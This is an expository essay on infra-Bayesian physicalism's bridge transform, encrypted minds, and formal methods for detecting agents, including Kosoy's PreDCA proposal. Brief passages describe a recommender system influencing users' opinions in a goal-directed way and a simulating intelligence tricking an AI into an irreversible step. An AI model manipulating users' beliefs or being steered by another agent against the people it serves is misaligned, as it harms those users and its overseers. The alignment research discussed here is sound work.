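In the lamp example, 0.3 is only an upper limit on the probability that the program is unrealised. The original transform also allows that the program is certainly running. If we replace α in any contribution in Br(Θ) with a smaller set that still contains the actual outputs, the second condition discards at least as much weight as before, so what remains is no larger. Because Θ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, the new contribution also belongs to Br(Θ). We can shrink α this way until it contains only the actual outputs, which means that every program is running.

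So the original transform can establish that a program is running but can never rule it out. Kosoy defends this result on the grounds that any description of the world might be incomplete. A description in terms of quantum fields might leave out some smaller structure, and a reasoner can't rule out that this structure runs further programs. Learning more details about the world can then only narrow the possibilities, which is convenient in a theory of learning.

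The result severely limits what an agent can want. The agent's loss function L(y, α) depends on what programs output and which facts about them the world settles, so the agent can't care about physical objects directly. An agent that wanted paperclips, for example, would want the world to run computations of a physics that contains paperclips, and a perfect simulation would satisfy it as well as real paperclips would.

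Suppose an agent judges its options by their worst cases, and assigns a loss of 0 to a world that runs nothing and a loss of 10 to a world that runs a person in agony. If it prevents the agony, the worst case is that the same program is running somewhere unnoticed, so the loss is still 10 and the agent has no reason to prevent the agony. A preference against running a program can never affect what such an agent does, so Kosoy and Appel require that running more programs never increases the loss. They call this the monotonicity principle.

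For a selfish agent that can experience only a red room and a green room, the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

The loss function that Kosoy and Appel suggest for selfish agents counts only the copy that is best off. Additional copies of a selfish agent can therefore never make things worse, and death is the worst thing that can happen to it. For an agent that cares about the world as a whole, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values.

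Most people disagree, since they can describe lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel considered several explanations. People may not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism may be wrong. People who seem to prefer death to a bad life may be giving some probability to an afterlife, since nobody has died and learned what follows. Or people may be mistaken and ought to accept the principle. The afterlife explanation doesn't fit someone who is confident that death is the end and still prefers it to torture. That preference seems coherent, so the principle counts against the original transform as a general account of agents.

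### The conservative transform

Ogren's April 2025 post presents a new version, for which Kosoy devised the mathematics. It replaces the original "liberal" transform with a conservative one, which treats a program as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason to think it is.

The construction starts with the liberal transform. It orders contributions by how much they leave open, so that moving weight from a set α to a larger set moves a contribution up the order. It keeps only the contributions that no other contribution exceeds in this order. It applies the replacing and discarding steps to these for every function s, then adds all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions.

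In the lamp example, the liberal transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.3 that the program is unrealised, while the conservative transform allows only 0.3. Under the conservative transform, if the lamp ignored the program, the program would certainly be unrealised. An agent could therefore prefer that a program not run, and act on that preference, so the monotonicity principle no longer holds.

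Ogren shows that the results are coherent in the sense that a hypothesis can't include the claim that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the world computes 7 × 9 somewhere. He also shows that applying the conservative transform to such a hypothesis, with α in place of the physical state, returns the same hypothesis.

The repair has a drawback, which Ogren illustrates with a world that has only one possible physical state and a program that outputs either 1 or 2. If the reasoner has no idea which number the program outputs, the conservative transform implies that the program is certainly not running. If the reasoner then learns the mathematical fact that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, although nothing physical has changed. The liberal transform avoids this reversal because it allows from the start that the program might be running.

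Kosoy has also used the theory to interpret quantum mechanics, arguing that the universe settles the results of all possible measurements, each with its usual probabilities, but with complete Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. Several of the proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, so the conservative transform leaves this work to be redone. Kosoy thinks a version of the principle still holds as a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that it is not.

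### Whether the answer is objective

Chalmers wanted there to be an objective fact about whether an object runs a given program. The bridge transform is an exact mathematical operation, so everyone who applies it to the same hypothesis gets the same answer. But a hypothesis is somebody's belief, so people with different beliefs can get different answers.

Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves. If a hypothesis asserts a fact F about programs, F always counts as one of the facts that the world settles. They suggest that this may be less subjective than it looks, because an agent that has learned F is part of the physical world, and the state of its brain or memory now depends on F. Another agent who knows that the first is rational, and knows what it has learned, would have to agree that the world settles F.

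This reply works for facts that somebody has already learned, but it locates the computation in the wrong place. If an astronomer works out the output of a program that a distant computer may be running, the astronomer's brain depends on that output, but this doesn't settle whether the computer was running the program. The reply also doesn't apply to a world without reasoners, where a computationalist would still want to say that some programs are running.

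The transform gives an informative answer only when applied to the beliefs of someone who knows how the physical world depends on the outputs of programs but doesn't know the outputs. If it is applied to the complete truth about the world instead, every program counts as running. This is because the complete truth includes what every program outputs, so it allows only one list in Γ, and the set α can then contain only that list. To get an objective answer, one would have to identify the right state of partial ignorance.

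Kosoy and Appel's candidate is a prior, a starting set of beliefs, that favours simple hypotheses. It would also deal with the triviality arguments about rocks, because a hypothesis that tied a rock's vibrations to a person's program would have to be extremely long. The agent would start with many possible connections between physics and programs and use evidence to narrow them down. But Kosoy and Appel still list defining a natural prior of this kind as an open problem, so for now the transform derives the facts about implementation from assumptions that already connect programs with physics.

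This is still progress, because an agent could in principle learn a hypothesis, whereas somebody has to supply the graph that plays much the same role in functional decision theory. The theory also replaces the vague question of whether an object "really" runs a program with the question of which joint beliefs are reasonable, which people can investigate by comparing predictions.

### Soares's objection

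Nate Soares accepts that infra-Bayesian physicalism gives consistent answers to many questions and calls it a plausible guess. He objects that it doesn't dissolve the puzzles that make people want such a theory, such as whether logic or physics comes first, or whether he starts running a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. It doesn't show him where his original confusion came from.

Soares compares this with moral philosophy. Someone may be torn between thinking that morality must compel every rational being and thinking that nothing matters. Showing that person a consistent theory of goodness gives them no reason to believe it. A good explanation would help them see what was wrong with the assumption that created the dilemma. Soares also says that to take the theory seriously, he would have to believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to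 its physical state, and he sees no reason to believe this.

Kosoy instead judges a philosophical theory by whether it is mathematically elegant, meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. She agrees that explaining people's intuitions provides some evidence, but thinks the details of human psychology make this evidence noisy and that the explanations would differ from person to person.

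Kosoy's standard is fair for choosing between finished theories, but Soares's alcohol example identifies a real gap. To find out whether a drunk person runs a different program, one would first have to say which program the sober person runs and how its outputs relate to brain states. Soares is confused about exactly these things, and the theory takes them as its starting point. But his complaint doesn't show that the definition is wrong, since a definition of temperature can be correct without explaining why people used to confuse temperature with heat.

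Kosoy has moved further from ordinary physicalism on whether the additional assignment exists. She has renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism and says it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it holds that a physical theory has no meaning unless it comes with beliefs about computable mathematics. A physicalist could still use the bridge transform. The outputs of programs are mathematical facts that would hold in any physical world, so listing them alongside the physical state need not add anything to what exists. But Soares is right that the formalism doesn't determine which attitude to take.

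### Programs run under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them. The results are also encrypted, and both the data and the results look like random bits to anyone without the key. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025) uses this to argue that there could be minds no one could find, even with a complete description of the physical world.

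She imagines that someone encrypts a computation that runs a conscious mind but leaves the key beside the computer. Anyone could use the key to recover everything the mind did, including any essays it wrote about consciousness, so it would be odd if encryption had removed the mind. Moving the key one centimetre away shouldn't matter either, nor should repeating that step until the key is a light-year away. If someone then destroyed the key, an event so far from the computer could hardly make the mind vanish. So an encrypted mind could exist even if there were no key anywhere in the universe.

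One of Taylor's commenters pointed out that the example doesn't need consciousness. The encrypted program could be a simulated robot that senses a simulated room and draws conclusions about it. If the robot would be an agent without encryption, the same steps suggest that it is still an agent when encrypted.

The bridge transform supports most of this argument because its definition doesn't involve time or effort. If the key exists, the encrypted results for "turn left" and "turn right" are different physical states, and the key determines which is which. The program therefore runs, even if nobody could break the encryption in any practical amount of time. The key can be any distance away, because Φ describes the whole world.

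If the key is destroyed, whether the program still counts as running can depend on the type of encryption. Homomorphic encryption normally makes a message hard to find without removing it from the physical record. Someone with unlimited time could recover it by trying every key, so the program still counts as running. A one-time pad combines each bit of a message with a random bit. Suppose that the only trace of a program's output is a message encrypted in this way, and that nothing is left of the pad. The encrypted message is then equally likely to be any string of bits, regardless of the output, like the bit in the half-and-half mixture. The definition allows Φ to cover either the present state of the world or its whole history. The program may be unrealised in the first case, but it is realised in the second, because the history includes the pad.

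Taylor sees three possibilities if nobody could efficiently work out the contents of an encrypted mind from physics. The mind may know things that can't be efficiently worked out even from reality as a whole, reality may have more computing power than physics, or reality may contain information that physics leaves out. She finds the first the least intuitive, and the other two would make strict physicalism false.

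Another commenter objected that the same reasoning applies to rainbows. The state of the air and the light fixes how a rainbow looks from a given place, even if nobody could quickly calculate its appearance from the positions of all the particles. Taylor replied that it is unclear whether the rainbow calculation is so hard, and that encryption makes an existing problem easier to see. But the objection doesn't depend on the rainbow example, because supervenience sets no limit on how long it takes to work out the facts about minds from the physical facts. An encrypted agent is therefore compatible with physicalism in that sense.

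The encrypted robot also shows how much the transform's answer depends on mathematical knowledge. Someone who understands the encryption knows that the scrambled bits and the robot's decisions are linked. Their hypothesis includes that link, so the robot's program counts as running. Someone who doesn't understand the encryption may have a hypothesis on which the bits would be the same whatever the robot decided. The conservative transform would then lead them to conclude that the program is not running, even if they had a perfect record of every bit in the computer.

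## Detecting which processes are agents

The bridge transform is meant to show which programs a physical world runs, but not which of those programs are agents. Many, such as a pocket calculator's, are not. Researchers have proposed several methods for identifying agents, which start from different information: the laws of a small imaginary universe, a record of a system's behaviour, experiments on its surroundings, its source code, or its responses to test signals.

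### Patterns in a lawful universe

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) starts from a world in which nobody has marked any part as an agent. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, it is hard to see how an agent could make anything happen. Biehl points out that regions of space containing people still differ from regions without them, at least in that they are usually much more dangerous. The same laws hold in both, so he looks for the difference in the patterns that the laws produce.

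Biehl's universes are multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables that change in steps, where the present values fix the probabilities of the next ones. The Game of Life is one such universe, with a variable for each cell and no randomness. Following Barandiaran and colleagues, Biehl defines an agent as an entity that acts, perceives and pursues goals, and he tries to define these notions separately.

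A pattern consists of particular values of particular variables at particular times, such as all the cells that a glider switches on as it crosses the grid. Biehl counts a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, he divides the pattern x into parts x₁, x₂, …, xₖ and calculates

log [p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₖ))].

The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. It must be positive for every way of dividing the pattern, so only the smallest result matters.

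One of his simplest universes has two independent variables, A and B, that never change. Suppose each starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pattern "A is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has a probability of 1/2, and so does each of its two parts. The ratio is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2) = 2, or 1 bit, so this pattern is an entity. If we add "B is 1 now", the probability of the whole pattern falls to 1/4. Separating B from A gives a ratio of 1/4 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2) = 1, or 0 bits, so the larger pattern is just two unrelated things side by side.

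The idea suits organisms because, as Biehl notes, partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. But soap bubbles also pass the test, so he doesn't claim that every entity is an agent.

Many earlier methods pick out structures at one moment and then match them with structures at the next. This fails when two gliders collide and a single glider comes out, because nothing determines which of the two it is, if either. Biehl avoids the matching by testing whole patterns that extend across space and time. He needs entities that last because goals show up only in a series of actions, and identifying a goal requires knowing which actions belong to the same entity.

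Biehl considers the usual fixed boundary between agent and environment too restrictive, because a glider moves from cell to cell and exists only under some starting conditions. Under his more general definitions, an entity acts, roughly, when it could have continued differently in the same surroundings. It perceives when different surroundings would have changed how it continued.

Biehl leaves goals to later work, so his thesis describes how to find candidates for agents but not how to choose among them. Even finding the candidates is hard, because there are 115,975 ways to divide a pattern of just ten cells. Biehl accepts that nobody could apply the measure to a large system without major approximations.

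### Weighing agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) takes the boundary of a system as given and looks only at what the system does. It turns Dennett's question of which stance predicts a system best into a calculation. An observer can treat the system as a device and describe it with a rule from inputs to outputs, or treat it as an agent, describe its goal, and work out what it should do to reach that goal.

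Let x be the series of inputs and y the series of outputs. M_d is the probability that a device would have produced y from x, averaged over all the devices that the observer considers, with more weight on those that seemed more plausible beforehand. M_g is the same average for agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The agents can make mistakes. Each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over different values of ε.

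Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves one square at a time in any of four directions. Described as a device, it responds only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of square and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible rules. Described as an agent, it knows the map and wants to reach one of the balloons. The researchers chose the triangle's path and calculated how well each kind of description explained it.

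The table's two middle columns give the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation. The last column is rounded.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
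| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Heads for magenta, then switches to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means that the path is about 940 times as probable under the agents as under the devices. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach, so a device would be unlikely to get there. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if agents can switch goals. With one fixed goal, the figure for agents rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and devices explain the path better.

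These results depend on which goals the observer considers. The only goals in the experiment were the four balloons, so it did not test whether the triangle that turns at walls has the goal of avoiding walls. But considering every possible goal can make the test too permissive. McGregor and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy, some combination of goals and beliefs singles it out, so an observer who gave all such combinations equal weight could find an agent anywhere. The Bayesian test avoids this only if the observer gives complicated goals little weight.

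A natural way to do this is to give each device or goal a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe it. But a fairly short program could take any goal and calculate the best action, and that program is a device. Describing an agent as a device would then never take many more bits than describing its goal, so the two explanations would be hard to separate. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising devices for long calculations. Since their formula doesn't penalise agents for the same calculations, nearly everything might then look like an agent, so they propose penalising goals as well. The size of that penalty is a choice, which fits their view that the result is a subjective probability for a particular observer.

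### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it isn't trying to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test based only on what a system actually does might mistake the rock for an agent. They add that comparing description lengths doesn't help when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal is shorter to describe than the choice itself.

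Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise its profit does qualify, since it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

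Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If either p or q changes enough, the mouse should go left instead:

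| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Kenton and colleagues call p and q mechanisms, because they determine how X and U depend on other variables. D has a mechanism too, which is the mouse's policy π. An experimenter who didn't know that the mouse was an agent could find out in four steps:

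1. Hold everything fixed except one variable or mechanism, change that one, and see what else changes. This shows that D affects X and X affects U. It also shows that both p and q affect π, as an ordinary mechanism such as the slipperiness of ice would not be affected.
2. Find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, π no longer responds to p, so the mouse cared about its position only as a means. Nothing in the model depends on U, so there is nothing to cut off, and π still responds to q.
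3. Find out whether π responds to q because of what the choice achieves. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, π stops responding to q.
4. Label the variables. The link from q to π has passed both tests, so D is a decision and U is what the decision is for. Decisions and goals that such links connect belong to one agent.

The mouse must be able to find out about the changes. The experimenter can make each change permanent and put the mouse on the grid repeatedly until its behaviour settles.

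Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly, given five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- After every change, all agents choose the best policy available to them.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
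- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to others in the way π responds to q.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is the most demanding, since no real mouse always chooses the best policy. The theorem shows that the procedure works when agents are perfectly rational. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

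Kenton and colleagues also describe cases that break the first assumption. If a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the procedure detects one agent instead of two. If two agents each make a choice that affects only the other's success, the procedure can miss an agent altogether.

The labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, the mouse would seem to want to be on the right for its own sake. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents found. In a common design for learning programs, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. The procedure identifies the actor as an agent that aims to follow the advice and the critic as an agent that aims to match its predictions to the rewards. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent whose goal is to get rewards.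 Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, although only the one with fewer variables directly shows that the whole program is trying to influence its surroundings.

The procedure can be used to check arguments about what a program is trying to do. Some researchers suggested that a content recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions if it maximised clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If a company builds it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the model, and therefore the system's policy. By their test, the system may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

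A commenter on the team's online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that the method treats an agent's policy as fixed within a single interaction. People who reflect on what they are doing can change their policy after one surprising event, and others who know this will plan for it. This limits the method's use for people more than for mice.

### Scoring programs against random policies

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure how well a program pursues a given goal by how few random policies would do at least as well. Let L be a loss function, which gives lower values to better results, let G* be the policy that the program follows, and let π be a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. The score is

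g = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)].

The program scores 1 bit if half of all random policies do as well as it does, and 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 does, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. In the physicalist version, the losses come from the program's hypotheses about the whole world, and the bridge transform is used to find where the program is running.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a thermostat takes a single reading, COLD or WARM, and responds with ON or OFF. There are four possible policies, and only one keeps the room comfortable in both cases. If all four are equally likely under the baseline, the thermostat that follows this policy scores 2 bits. Over three readings, a policy must specify a response to each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible series of readings, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. If these are also equally likely and every mistake makes the room less comfortable, the same thermostat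 scores 14 bits, and its score keeps growing as the period gets longer.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. Suppose it gives the thermostat's rule a probability of 1/8. A policy drawn at random from the baseline then has at least a 1/8 chance of doing as well as the thermostat, so the thermostat can't score more than 3 bits, however long it runs. In general, a policy that takes n bits to describe can't score much more than n bits on such a baseline. A high score therefore requires a policy that is effective and complicated.

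The score g depends on a goal, and usually nobody knows a program's goal in advance. Kosoy proposes looking for a simple goal that the program pursues well. If K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of a goal U, the best candidate has the highest value of g − K(U). A table scores extremely well on the goal of being exactly that table, but describing this goal takes so many bits that subtracting K(U) cancels the high score.

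This correction also depends on the baseline. Suppose a brain takes n bits to describe and makes m yes-or-no choices. If the baseline treats all series of choices as equally likely, the goal "do exactly what this brain does" scores m bits and takes about n bits to describe. Once m is much larger than n, this empty goal looks better than any real one. A baseline that favours simple policies limits the score to about n bits, so the advantage disappears.

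Kosoy is fairly confident that the definition of g is close to correct, but much less confident in the formula for inferring goals, which she calls her best guess after working on it for a short time. She suspects that the goals of imperfect agents will remain somewhat ambiguous. She hopes for a theorem showing that anyone who observed an agent with a high enough score for long enough could work out its goal almost completely.

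### Finding the people who came before an AI

In 2022 Kosoy used the score in a proposal called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). It aims for an AI that finds the people who existed before it and helps them get what they want, without its designers having to write down what a person is or what people value.

For each of its hypotheses about the universe, the AI works out which programs are running and which of those are agents. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed a policy that would have prevented the AI's program from ever running. For example, an engineer who could have cancelled the project is a precursor. The AI then decides which precursors are people, infers their goals and combines those goals. Because it only counts people who came before it, the AI can't make its task easier by changing what people want later.

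The precursors would include many people who are not the AI's users. Kosoy suggests choosing the agent with the closest causal connection to the AI. For instance, a user sees almost everything the AI displays, so the user's observations carry a lot of information about the AI's actions.

Classification also has to deal with the possibility that an AI might come to believe it is inside a simulation run by another intelligence. The simulator could make the simulation match the real world until a crucial moment, then change it so that the AI takes an irreversible step in the simulator's favour. In such a hypothesis, the simulator is a precursor because it could have decided not to run the AI. Kosoy plans to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a person, an animal or an earlier AI.

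Kosoy has several doubts about the plan. The definition can fail to identify an engineer as a precursor if a hypothesis implies that the engineer certainly builds the AI, because the hypothesis then contains no possibility in which the engineer doesn't. She suggests also examining vaguer versions that leave the engineer's decision open. She has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. Also, once the AI was sure who its users were and what their goals were, it would defer to them only as far as their goals required.

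Soto (2022) argues in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, rather than the programs it runs. His example is a pair of programs, one looking for a proof that a formal system is consistent and the other looking for a contradiction in it. If one succeeds, the other can't. Suppose only one of them is running. Imagining a different result for the other would still mean imagining a different result for the one that is running, and therefore a different universe. The bridge transform therefore counts both as running.

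This is harmless when two calculators differ only in a minus sign, but it matters more for PreDCA, because an AI that looked for people this way might find agents that nobody would say were there. Soto doubts that Kosoy can fix this without substantially changing the theory, because the problem follows from the theory's basic ideas. He also notes that the number of copies of a program has no definite value in the theory, although many people think it matters how many people want something.

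His main worry is that PreDCA may not remove the original danger. To learn about the real world, the AI has to search an enormous number of hypotheses, and its designers still have to keep it from adopting the harmful ones. Kosoy answers that a simulation must reproduce everything the AI can observe, including its exchanges with its user, so a simulator couldn't have a closer causal connection to the AI than the user has. She hopes to turn this argument into a theorem. Until she does, it is only a reason to think the search could be safe. She has said that a real-world demonstration of these ideas would take many people many years.

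### Three classes of information processing

The methods so far concentrate on what systems achieve. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* looks instead at how a system changes the information that it receives. It divides systems into three classes, where I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise:

| Class | Equation | Description |
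|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t) | The system scales its input without changing it in any other way |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, and may have a memory |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | The system's own responses change the rule that it applies next |

An agent must be in Class III, but not every system in Class III is an agent. The idea is that a system with a fixed rule only reacts, even if it has a memory.

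The preprint illustrates the classes with three simulated devices: a switch that alternates between two fixed strengths, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received), and a memristor with added variables that slowly adjust its sensitivity. Plotting each device's output against a regularly varying input gives straight lines for the switch, a loop that repeats exactly for the ordinary memristor, and a loop that gradually shifts for the adaptive one. The repeating loop is a sign of memory, and the shifting loop is a sign that the device's rule is changing.

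Two further tests put the devices in the same order. When the input's frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, the adaptive memristor amplified the signal more and more after about 30 seconds, while the ordinary memristor settled at a constant level. When the input alternated, the switch responded at once and the ordinary memristor responded after a small, constant delay, but the adaptive memristor's delay kept growing.

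These tests work on any material, which is useful for comparing chips with living nerve cells. But the division between Classes II and III is less objective than it looks from the equations. The ordinary memristor's resistance also changes with its past, and the preprint counts this as a change of state under a fixed rule. The adaptive memristor's additional variables follow fixed equations too, so one could count them as part of its state and put the device in Class II. Likewise, the two equations for Class III form a single fixed rule if T is counted as part of the system's state. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as state and what as rule, even though the preprint rejects the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference.

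### A thermostat, a bacterium and a lookup table

The five methods need different information and rest on different views of agency:

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Closest view of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated patterns | The laws of a small universe | Entities, actions and perceptions | Agents are self-maintaining systems |
| Bayesian test | A record of inputs and outputs | A probability that the system is an agent | The intentional stance |
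| Causal experiments | Experiments on chosen variables | A graph of decisions and goals | The intentional stance, with counterfactuals |
| Score g | A program, a goal and a baseline | A number of bits | Computationalism |
| Processing classes | The system's dynamics or its responses to signals | Class I, II or III | Agency depends on inner organisation |

Three simple systems show where the methods disagree: a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and a table that lists a person's response to every possible history of inputs. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results.

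| Method | Thermostat | Bacterium | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated patterns | Probably an entity, goals untested | Probably an entity, goals untested | Depends on the device that stores it |
| Bayesian test | Borderline | Probably borderline | Agent |
| Causal experiments | Not by itself | Probably not by itself | Agent |
| Score g | Low | Probably low | The same as the person |
| Processing classes | Not an agent | Possibly an agent | Not an agent by the definition |

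Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the "knife edge" between devices and agents. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the right temperature" are about equally simple, so neither description has much advantage. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn it on when the air was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy no longer does.

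Even this verdict depends on the choice of variables. If the heater became half as powerful, the thermostat would keep it on for longer. An experimenter who used daily hours of heating as the decision variable would see this adaptation and might label the thermostat an agent.

The processing classes exclude the thermostat, although *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* is inconsistent about why. It puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are two names for the same kind of device. Class II fits better, since an output of ON or OFF doesn't determine the exact temperature. The simulated switch is also a poor model of a thermostat, because it alternates on a fixed schedule regardless of its input.

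A bacterium follows a rule nearly as short as the thermostat's. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising. The goal of reaching sugar is also short to state, and the bacterium's wandering path is far from the best route, so the Bayesian test would probably not give a clear answer. If experimenters arranged for rising sugar to lead to poison, a single bacterium would probably keep following the sugar, while its descendants might evolve a different response. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent would then be the bacterium together with its evolutionary history. The processing classes separate the bacterium from the thermostat more clearly. The bacterium's receptors become less sensitive to a chemical after exposure to it for a while, so the same concentration has a different effect later, which plausibly puts the bacterium in Class III.

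An argument from Orseau and colleagues supports the opposite view of the lookup table. They discuss a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The network is therefore easier to describe with the intentional stance, even though it only reacts. The same reasoning applies far more strongly to a table that lists all of a person's responses.

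The table would also pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it covers every possible history, including those in which the person discovers that an action has a new effect and starts to act differently. In an experiment with repeated trials, the table would adapt whenever the person did. A table that listed one response to each present input would never adapt.

If g depends only on the policy, the table gets the same score as the person. This is a problem for computationalists who think that the table runs the wrong program to be an agent. The physicalist version doesn't clearly help them, because under the bridge transform, someone who knows that the table and the person's program always give the same outputs must conclude that a world that runs one also runs the other.

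Only the processing classes exclude the table, because its rule for getting from a history to a response never changes. But the tests in the preprint measure only inputs and outputs, which are exactly the same for the table and the person. If the person's responses drifted as Class III requires, the table's would too. An experimenter would have to look inside the table to find out that it was in Class II.
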